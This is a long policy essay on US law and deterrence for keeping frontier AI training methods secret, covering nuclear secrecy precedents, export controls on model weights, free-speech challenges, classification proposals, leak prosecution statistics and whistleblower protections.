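The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, treats all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, no matter who owns it, as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. Someone who discloses it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can get life in prison. The maximum is ten years for someone who only has reason to believe the disclosure will have that effect.

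An AI company could accidentally produce Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act if a model worked out part of a nuclear bomb design during a safety test. The record of that test would then be secret too. But the Act doesn't cover the method that made the model so capable.

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine from publishing an article. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, had spent months working out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read encyclopedias, toured weapons factories and questioned scientists, but never had access to classified documents. He concluded that radiation from a small atomic bomb compresses the hydrogen fuel before it ignites, which was broadly correct. He and *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy mostly stifled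 public debate.

The editors sent drafts out for checking. One reached a professor at MIT, who passed it to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department Morland's sketches. Officials said the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March 1979.

Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication the next day and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous industrial resources, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but that he might help to bring about a nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the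 Pentagon Papers, but Warren pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act, unlike the laws in that case, expressly let the government ask for an injunction.

The secret then began to come out in other ways. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Officials said they had declassified the reports by mistake, and Judge Warren kept the injunction in place. The lawsuit had also encouraged other amateurs to try to work out the bomb's design. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described it in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley that planned to print the letter, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily, published it. The government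 dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue, and prosecutors charged nobody.

The injunction delayed the article by about six months. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so the decision is weak authority for letting courts silence someone who worked out a secret from public sources. The Act's defenders can fairly say that Morland published a principle, not an engineering design, and that the designs have mostly stayed secret. An AI company may find it harder to keep the details secret once the principle is known, because a skilled team with enough chips can sometimes turn a short description of a training method into working code.

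### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can impose secrecy on a private invention, but only after someone applies for a patent on it. If a defence agency advises that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the applicant not to disclose the invention without permission. An applicant who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Officials must review each order every year, and the inventor can ask for compensation. Around 6,000 orders are in force.

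In 1978 the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose a secrecy order on a patent application for an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within about two months, after academics protested. A laboratory that wants to keep its best training methods as trade secrets doesn't apply for patents on them, so the Act doesn't cover those methods.

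### When a conversation is an export

Export controls cover private research. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, apply to technology as well as goods. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that any release of technology or source code to a "foreign person" in the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled technique to a Chinese colleague on a work visa is therefore exporting it to China.

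The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Linwei Ding was a permanent resident, so Google could show him controlled designs without a licence.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination and sometimes the recipient. The US Bureau of Industry and Security lists some methods for making advanced chips, but it doesn't generally list methods for training AI models, so most people can share those with most countries without a licence. Stricter rules apply to embargoed countries, and to anyone who knows the technology is going to a military intelligence agency in China or Russia. A person who wilfully breaks these rules faces up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for each count of ordinary trade secret theft. In some cases, prosecutors could therefore use export law against an insider who sells a training method abroad.

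Export controls would be much harder to apply to an insider who posts the research for everyone. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology falls outside the regulations once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, confirms that this includes posting on a public website. So an engineer might commit a crime by emailing a controlled method to a laboratory in Beijing, but not by posting it on a public website.

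A prosecutor could reply that an employee has no right to publish the company's secrets. Older official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives this argument a little support. Under that guidance, researchers needed no licence for results that their own planned publication would make public, but the answer would differ if an employer had restricted publication. However, the guidance concerned researchers' own results, and the exemption doesn't require the owner's consent. Even if a court accepted the argument against the leaker, the ruling might not stop readers from sharing what they had found.

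The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts published information from export controls, but it has made exceptions for some encryption software and for files for 3D-printing guns. It could try to add an exception for model weights, but it would have to defend the change against a free speech challenge.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first US export control specifically on model weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited exports of advanced chips around the world. The control covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted weights that anyone could download and those of closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An exception let companies based in the United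 States and certain allied countries send weights to most places. The rule did not control the algorithmic insights behind the weights.

Companies were due to comply by 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which BIS said would have "stifled American innovation". But the administration did not formally repeal the rule then, and Pillsbury, another law firm, said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also removed the category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

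Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the power to regulate everything the rule covers. The rule may slow a foreign company that has obtained a stolen training method, but it doesn't restrict disclosure of the method.

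### The order against Anthropic

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has used such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence before any foreign national in any country could use them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the requirement covered its own foreign employees, and that it had to switch the models off for all customers to comply. Officials feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US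 saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow way around the safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things.

Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It withdrew the whole order after about three weeks. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security problems. The withdrawal, quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also ended the licence requirement for deemed exports of the models.

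The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised for years that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review argues that a customer who types a question never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has not "released" them. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped the consultation legally required before controlling an emerging technology. A customer sued, but no court appears to have decided whether the order was lawful.

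These objections would be weaker if a letter covered research instead of access. An employee who handles the weights or reads the training code receives the technology itself. Once the department knew about a particular discovery, it could probably order a laboratory to get a licence before its foreign staff learned of it, at least if the department could link the discovery to one of the dangers in the regulations.

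The government might learn of some discoveries through its reviews of new models. In a June 2026 executive order, the president asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary and the testing framework is confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The order concerns the release of models, so an employee who leaks a method doesn't violate it.

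### Source code as speech

Researchers have challenged export controls on free speech grounds. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then treated strong encryption as a weapon, told him he needed an arms export licence to publish the code. He sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. She later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

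In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that the export licensing rules for encryption code unconstitutionally restrained speech. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, had no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. But the court withdrew the opinion to hear the case again with more judges, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules on encryption code. The rehearing never took place, so the ruling isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), however, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

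A research paper on AI training would have at least as strong a claim to protection as Bernstein's code. Model weights would have a weaker claim, because people don't learn ideas by reading billions of numbers. Courts also allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that the same kind of DVD program Andrew Bunner had posted was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it. Courts might therefore uphold a licensing system for dangerous AI methods if it were narrow, had short deadlines and let researchers appeal to a judge. The June 2026 order was neither narrow nor clear about its standards, and the Export Control Reform Act excludes the usual route for challenging an agency's decisions in court.

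### Proposals to classify AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually run the most advanced AI research as a national security project. He argued that the laboratories were failing to protect algorithmic insights from China, and that researchers would have to work in secure government facilities. Congress could instead leave the work in private hands but make certain AI research secret by law from the start, as nuclear weapons data is.

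The best argument for classification is that it would base the penalty on how dangerous the disclosure is. Prosecutors would not have to show that the secret had commercial value or that the leaker wanted someone to profit. To prevent leaks, the government could also vet staff, keep files on isolated networks and share each discovery only with people who need it. A company under commercial pressure may not take these precautions voluntarily.

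Classification would not prevent independent discovery. For example, a US secrecy law would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing its reasoning model. Classification might still be worthwhile if a few months' delay gave defenders time to prepare, as with a flaw in widely used software. It makes less sense for a technique that several countries are about to find anyway.

Classification would also shut many AI researchers out of their own work, because security clearances are generally for US citizens. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China, found that of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some have since become US citizens. Those shut out could continue their work elsewhere, as the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen did. The United States withdrew his clearance in 1950, while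 he was at Caltech, on suspicion of communism. It deported him in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

The constitutional problem depends on how the government imposes secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, and awarded the government his profits from a book he had published without review. AI researchers who accept a clearance would make similar promises. A law that bound people who had made no such promise, including university researchers, would raise the questions that *The Progressive* left unanswered. Such a law would also have to define the research it restricts. This would be harder than defining hydrogen bomb designs, which have few other uses, because a method that makes a model better at hacking may also make it better at medicine.

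Classification could also hide evidence that AI systems are unsafe. Outside researchers could not check a classified model's test results. An insider who gave those results to a journalist could face the Espionage Act, which has no defence for disclosures in the public interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has complained even about the present voluntary system, telling the White House that it should publish its testing framework.

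*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from nuclear regulation without making all the research secret. It calls for a published scale of AI hazards, with stronger safeguards at each higher level, and for independent examiners inside the companies. This would preserve more scrutiny than classification, but it relies on the companies to keep dangerous methods from leaking. The government could also classify a few specific results, such as a working weapon design or a code-breaking attack, which seems easier to defend than classifying all frontier research.

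### Banning the research itself

Some proposals would restrict who may do the research and with whom. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China and to stop Americans from working on AI with Chinese companies. The bill relied on the penalties in export law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it, proposes much stricter controls. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the January 2025 rule, and put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. It would also ban research that makes training more efficient or otherwise brings superintelligence closer.

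MIRI's proposed treaty covers research because a limit on computing power alone wouldn't last. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a training run of 10^24 operations could match one of today's runs of 10^26 in about four and a half years. Stopping the research would prevent leaks of its results and, unlike classification, would also address independent discovery, at least in the countries that joined.

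Enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors can look for data centres by their size and electricity use, but two researchers working at a whiteboard are very hard to detect. The draft allows for measures such as interviewing researchers, which would be intrusive and might still miss people working in secret. China and the United States would both have to join, and each would suspect the other of secretly continuing the research.

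The Supreme Court also made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override the US Constitution. Congress could probably ban large experiments more easily than papers or conversations about them, because an experiment is mainly conduct rather than speech. But many algorithmic insights begin as small experiments that cost little more than a laptop. Safety researchers use the same experiments to find out why models misbehave, and what they learn about how a model trains can often help someone else train a better one.

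## Whether the threat of punishment deters leaks

A prison sentence or a damages award can't make a published method secret again, so it is useful mainly for discouraging other insiders. How well it does so depends on what they want and how likely they think they are to be found out. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary crime and from leaks of government secrets. It suggests that a higher chance of detection deters people more than a longer sentence does, and that neither does much to stop someone who has already decided to accept the punishment.

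### The decision as a bet

Economists usually treat breaking the law as a bet, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Applied to leaks, it predicts that a person will disclose a secret if

gain > probability of punishment × loss from punishment

The loss includes prison, fines, damages, a ruined career and having to hand back the gain. Economists value prison in money as the amount the person would pay to avoid it.

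Suppose an engineer can sell a training method for $1 million and would lose $4 million in total if punished. Selling pays as long as the chance of punishment is below 25 per cent (1/4). If Congress then lengthens the prison term, and the engineer counts the extra time as a further $0.5 million loss, the threshold falls to about 22 per cent (1/4.5). The longer sentence therefore changes the decision only if the engineer estimates the chance of punishment at between 22 and 25 per cent.

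An engineer who puts the risk of being caught at 10 per cent would still sell unless the total loss reached $10 million. But monitoring that raised the risk to 30 per cent would deter the same engineer without a longer sentence.

In the formula, doubling the certainty of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. In practice there is usually more room to raise certainty, because people can't pay more than they own and the tenth year in prison probably frightens them less than the first. The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk. Someone who hates gambling might refuse to sell at a 10 per cent risk even though the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment, and a very harsh penalty would especially deter that person.

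No realistic penalty, however, would deter a principled discloser who values the outcome at $100 million. Even if punishment were certain, the gain would far exceed a loss of $4 million or $4.5 million. The loss would have to be at least 25 times the original $4 million, and hardly any engineer has that much to lose.

But this assumes that the discloser is sure of success and cares about the outcome as much as about their own money. If they think disclosure has only a 2 per cent chance of achieving anything, the expected gain is $2 million, and a 50 per cent chance of losing $4 million is enough to deter them. If they are sure of success but value benefits to strangers a hundredth as much as benefits to themselves, the $100 million counts as $1 million, and they face the same choice as the engineer who wanted to sell.

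The threat of punishment may well deter people who are only half convinced that they should leak. It is least likely to deter those who feel certain, including those who are wrong.

### What criminologists have found

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* (2017), as he did in an influential 2013 review, that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, agrees in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

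Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. One was a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, made them much more likely to pay. Another examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. It compared people convicted of two such crimes with people tried for two but convicted of only one. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower in the first group. So severity had some effect there, though the researchers thought the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

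The other three studies found no deterrent effect. One looked at much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. The other two looked at young people who reached the age at which adult courts, with their harsher penalties, would try them. In one of these two, young men at that age raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by about five percentage points, but the study found no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

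The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes mainly from policing. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark, and street robbery rose sharply. Later studies found that crime also responds to smaller changes in policing. When terrorism alerts brought extra police to the centre of Washington, D.C., crime there fell. In an experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at the most troubled addresses reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent.

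The Danish case also gives a reason for caution in applying these results to leaks. Fraud rose much less than robbery when the police disappeared, presumably because officers on the street had never done much to prevent it. Copying a training method is more like fraud, so more police would do little to prevent it, though a company's own monitoring might deter it as police deter robbery.

Nagin also thinks police deter crime mostly by standing guard so that the offence never happens, and less by catching offenders afterwards. He thinks better investigations probably don't raise the risk of arrest much. If the same holds inside a laboratory, a system that flags a large data transfer as it happens should deter more than an FBI inquiry months later.

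In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about 20 years of economics research and called the evidence for deterrence mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. AI researchers have very attractive legal work, which probably keeps most of them from leaking. But taking a job with a rival is also one of the easiest ways for them to profit from what they know.

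### Do the results apply to engineers?

Most of these studies concern people who are much more likely than engineers to commit street crime. Engineers at AI companies are on average older than the young men in the studies of adult courts, can afford lawyers and are used to planning years ahead. They may therefore pay more attention to the length of a sentence than a teenager stealing a car does.

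Engineers also have more to lose than repeat offenders before any sentence begins. Nagin suggests that certainty may matter so much because people can lose their job, their standing and their family's respect through an arrest alone. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) points out that repeat offenders have already suffered these losses. Most engineers have not. Xuechen Li lost his job offer from OpenAI although no court had found that he did anything wrong, and for someone in his position the losses that follow detection may be most of the punishment.

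Harsher sentences might still deter trade secret theft. Nagin's main finding is that making long sentences longer achieves little, but he thinks that lengthening short ones can have a real effect, as the trial with unpaid fines suggests. Sentences for stealing AI secrets are short. Linwei Ding, for example, got just under 12 months. Raising a typical sentence from a few months to a few years might therefore deter more than raising a 10-year sentence to 15.

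Nagin notes that this research concerns the chance of being caught, not the chance of prison once caught. So it gives a company good reason to monitor its files, but doesn't show whether prosecuting a thief deters others more than firing the thief would.

People respond to the risk they perceive, which often differs greatly from the actual risk, according to a review published by the research company NSI (2024). A company that secretly installs excellent monitoring may catch leakers but won't deter them. People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. Mapping Ignorance reports an argument that when the perceived chance of detection is very low, even a small increase can have a large effect. A few well-publicised convictions might therefore frighten more people than the true odds justify.

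### Evidence from job moves

It is hard to measure directly whether trade secret laws reduce theft, because nobody knows how many thefts companies fail to discover. A rise in prosecutions could mean more theft or better detection. Job changes are easier to count, and two studies of non-compete clauses offer indirect evidence of how strongly legal threats affect skilled workers.

In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, as part of a broader reform of competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) tracked inventors through patent records and found that job moves in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to states that still did not enforce non-competes. In 2015 Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) found that job moves rose by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per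 cent.

These effects are modest, even though a former employer can usually find out where someone now works. A secret sale of a training method is much harder to detect, so the law may deter it less. On the other hand, theft carries heavier penalties than breaking a non-compete, and most people think it is wrong. The studies also provide little evidence about leaks, because most people who change jobs steal nothing. Together with the evidence that NDAs suppress complaints about employers, they show that legal threats influence ordinary workers, but they do not show that such threats stop determined thieves.

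### Long sentences for government leakers

Leaks of classified information are a better test of whether severe punishment deters, because the Espionage Act allows long sentences and the United States has imposed several. Chelsea Manning, a soldier, gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables and many other files in 2010. In August 2013, a military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Obama later shortened her sentence, and she left prison in 2017 after about seven years in custody.

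Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, received 63 months in prison in 2018 for leaking a single report on Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. In 2024 a judge sentenced Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, to 15 years. He had posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other matters to an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends. Others have received much less. Stephen Kim, a State Department expert on North Korea, got 13 months for leaking to a Fox News reporter, according to The Intercept's *The Espionage Act Is Again Deployed Against a Government Official Leaking* (2019).

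These examples did not deter everyone. When the first stories based on Edward Snowden's NSA files appeared in June 2013, Manning had been in custody for three years and was on trial. Teixeira began sharing documents after Winner had gone to prison. But such cases show only the people whom the threat failed to stop, and some of their colleagues may have kept quiet because of Manning's sentence.

### How rarely leakers face charges

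The chance of punishment for leaking to the press has been very low. US agencies sent the Justice Department an average of 39 reports of suspected criminal leaks a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021) counts at least 334 reports during President Trump's first term, but only eight people prosecuted for leaking classified information to the press.

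That is about one prosecution for every 42 reports, or 2.4 per cent. The figure is rough, since one defendant may be responsible for several leaks and agencies don't report every leak. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, puts the indictment rate over a longer period below 0.3 per cent, even counting only leaks that agencies had referred to prosecutors or that officials had documented publicly.

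If a leaker has a 0.3 per cent chance of losing the equivalent of $4 million, the expected punishment is only $12,000. At 2.4 per cent, it is $96,000. An official who thinks a leak will win a policy fight or please an influential journalist might easily consider it worth $12,000, so the model correctly predicts that such leaks will be common.

From 2005 to 2009, agencies sent about 185 reports of leaks, or 37 a year. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified suspects in 14 of them. The Justice Department told Congress, in a reply quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that prosecution was "extremely rare" even when there was a suspect.

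Agencies reported fewer leaks each year after 2017, down to 55 in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The crackdown promised by the Trump administration may have deterred leakers, but agencies may also have become less eager to report leaks, and 2017 was unusual because of the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Even in 2020, agencies reported more leaks than in an average year under Obama.

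### Why the government tolerates leaks

The usual explanation for the low rate of prosecution is that leakers are hard to find and that a trial can expose further secrets. David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, thinks both problems are real but explain only part of the low rate. In most cases a journalist knows who the source is, and the government could demand the journalist's testimony, but for decades Justice Department rules discouraged this. President Reagan tried to expand lie detector testing and tighten control of contacts with the press, but dropped the plan after three weeks when senior officials rebelled. In 1980 Congress passed a law to help courts handle classified evidence, but leak prosecutions did not visibly increase afterward.

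Pozen argues that the government prosecutes so few leakers partly because leaks are useful to the people in charge. Senior officials often give secrets to journalists themselves. In one survey he cites, nearly half of the senior officials who responded acknowledged having thought it appropriate to leak. Sometimes the White House has approved the disclosure, which makes it a "plant". A plant persuades the public only if it looks like a real leak. If prosecutors punished every unauthorised leak, readers would know that any secret still appearing in the newspapers had official approval. Many disclosures fall between plants and real leaks, with partial or implied approval, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". Tolerating leaks also placates journalists and members of Congress who would otherwise press for more openness.

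Officials who go too far in leaking are disciplined, but usually not in court. Their superiors may shout at them, exclude them from meetings or move them to obscure jobs. This can strongly deter someone whose influence depends on attending those meetings. It does very little to deter a soldier like Manning or a contractor like Snowden, who never attended them. Junior staff therefore have less to fear from informal discipline than their superiors do, and more to fear from prosecution.

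The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) thinks that Pozen underestimates the legal and technological obstacles to stopping leaks, and that public opinion also restrains elected leaders. A former FBI official who had worked on leak cases told The Intercept that leaks were "extremely hard to prove", because too many people usually have access to the information.

Recent events give some support to Pozen's view that the restraint was partly a choice. By July 2026 the second Trump administration had issued 15 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news organisations in 18 months, nearly all of them in leak investigations, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026). That was more than either of the two previous administrations had issued. In January federal agents had searched a Washington Post reporter's home and seized her phone and laptops.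 But Sagar could point out that these methods had produced few cases by then. The Tracker believed the man charged in connection with that search was the first person the second administration had charged with leaking to the press.

Only part of Pozen's explanation fits AI companies. An executive may be happy for a newspaper to learn that an impressive model is coming, and may not punish the employee who mentioned it. The company's leaders don't benefit when a competitor obtains the training method, so they have good reason to pursue whoever leaked it. But they may prefer to dismiss the leaker quietly, because a trial would publicise the company's poor security.

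### Millions of people with access to secrets

Even after Snowden's disclosures, some people argued that the government's record of keeping secrets was impressive. About five million people held US security clearances in 2013, and very few had ever leaked on principle. By this reasoning, if that many people can keep quiet, the leaders of a secret AI project have little to fear from their own staff.

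Suppose that 20 clearance holders leaked on principle over two decades. With five million people holding clearances in any one year, that is one such leak for every five million person-years. At the same rate, an AI company with 5,000 employees would expect one such leak every 1,000 years.

A company would be unwise to rely on this figure. The government investigates people before giving them a clearance, and those who distrust secrecy often don't apply. AI companies have hired many people who are deeply worried about the technology they are building. Daniel Kokotajlo published no technical secrets, but his refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement suggests that people willing to make sacrifices on principle are more common than one in a million at these companies.

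The estimate also includes only leaks that somebody noticed and attributed to a principled leaker. Most people with a clearance probably never see anything they would want to expose. A better estimate would compare the number who leaked with the number who saw something they thought the public should know, but nobody has counted the second group.

Even if principled leaks are rare, fear of punishment may not be the reason. Loyalty to colleagues, belief in the mission and doubt that a leak would change anything could also keep people from leaking. The low rate of prosecution is some evidence for these other explanations. Before 2009 the government had charged only a handful of people with leaking to the press, yet mass leaks on principle were already very rare. Fear may still have played a part, since few employees know how low the odds of prosecution are, and losing a clearance can end a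 career without a trial.

To isolate the effect of punishment, researchers would need to compare similar people with similar secrets who faced different penalties. Manning's sentence doesn't allow this comparison, because everyone with a clearance learned of it at the same time and agencies were also tightening security.

### People who spoke despite the risk

Studies of whistleblowers offer more detail about motives. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly chose 30 cases, including Manning and Winner, from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to judge what had encouraged each person to speak and what had held them back.

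At least 87 per cent appeared to have some moral motive. Many also had other motives. At least a third seemed to bear a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial incentive. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and 13 per cent received death threats. The lower end of a range counts only clear cases, and the upper end adds every case the sources left unclear.

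| Possible deterrent | Clearly present | Clearly absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| Social costs, such as losing colleagues' respect | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40% | 17% | 43% |
| Legal consequences | 17% | 40% | 43% |

Legal consequences come last in the table. This suggests that people who expose wrongdoing worry more about their jobs and friendships than about courts, although so many cases are unclear that the true order could be different. It fits Nagin's point about informal consequences. But most of these people were reporting fraud, safety violations or other wrongdoing. An engineer who publishes a training method has weaker legal protection and would have more reason to fear the law.

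The doubt that anyone would act matters for the $100 million example. At least 12 of the 30 had this doubt and spoke anyway. Others with the same doubt may have stayed silent rather than risk their careers for nothing. An employer that ignores internal warnings could therefore discourage some reports without threatening anybody.

The study cannot measure how many people punishment deterred, because everyone in it spoke. Thirteen of the 30 clearly feared retaliation but spoke anyway. The 30 cases would look the same whether that fear had silenced five other people or 5,000. Beri and Baker acknowledge the problem and tried to reduce it by gathering information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish as data. Their sample also favours famous cases, which probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity.

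For the same reason, the 87 per cent share of moral motives doesn't necessarily hold for everyone who discloses secrets. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out the engineer who quietly sells files to a competitor, and may also leave out people who meant well but did harm, since the public doesn't usually celebrate them.

### Raising the chance of detection

If the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, a company can probably do more to deter theft than Congress can by lengthening sentences. *Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015), an essay by a law professor at Syracuse University, discusses non-legal ways to prevent leaks. AI companies' main options are to limit access, keep logs and do the most sensitive work in small teams.

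Access limits help deter leaks because an investigation normally starts with a list of everyone who could have known the secret. The Justice Department told Congress that the most common gap in agencies' reports was the lack of such a list. Investigators may never narrow down the suspects if 1,000 people have read a document, but if only ten have, each knows that suspicion will soon fall on them, which may be enough to deter a leak.

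Logs can link a person to a file if somebody reads them. Li and Ding had weeks or months to pass on any files they took before xAI and Google began investigating them. An alert within minutes can stop a transfer as well as identify who attempted it. After Snowden, the NSA announced a rule requiring a second person to be present when system administrators handled certain sensitive data. This is close to Nagin's idea of standing guard. Logs do much less to protect an algorithmic insight, and keeping the team small is probably a better safeguard for that.

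These measures can lead researchers to repeat related work they can't see or miss flaws in it, and they leave fewer people able to notice that a project has become dangerous. Pozen describes how secrecy can also lead to more secrecy. Leaders who fear leaks share information with fewer people, the people they exclude resent it and talk to the press, and the leaders then exclude even more people. He thinks this happened under Presidents Nixon and George W. Bush.

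Better detection also does little to deter someone who leaks on principle and intends to be identified. Snowden revealed his name within days of the first stories. Someone like him already expects the authorities to know who did it, so logs add nothing to the threat of punishment. A company can still keep such a person from seeing the most dangerous research, but it has to restrict access before it knows who would leak.

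## Disclosures the law protects

An insider can sometimes expose a danger lawfully, even if the evidence contains a trade secret. Whether the law protects the disclosure depends mainly on what the insider discloses, to whom, and why. An engineer who privately shows a prosecutor evidence of fraud has a good chance of protection. The same engineer would probably lose that protection by posting the file online, and would certainly lose it by selling the file to a competitor.

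### The immunity in trade secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). It also protects people who include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. The secret's owner can't sue them, and prosecutors can't charge them, under any federal or state trade secret law.

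An insider only has to suspect a violation, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection. The word "solely" is a bigger problem, because an engineer who wants to stop a fraud may also be angry with the boss or hope for a reward, and it is unclear how strictly judges would treat such mixed motives.

Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee over a leak, but can't collect exemplary damages or legal fees. On the earlier figures for a wilful disclosure, this would reduce the most an engineer could owe from $45 million to $15 million.

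The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, the public, independent safety researchers or foreign regulators. It also doesn't cover conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is a serious omission in AI because few laws forbid a company to build or release a dangerous model. It applies only to trade secret law, so the company might still sue for breach of contract. However, courts often refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime to the authorities. The immunity doesn't protect someone who breaks into files they had no right to open.

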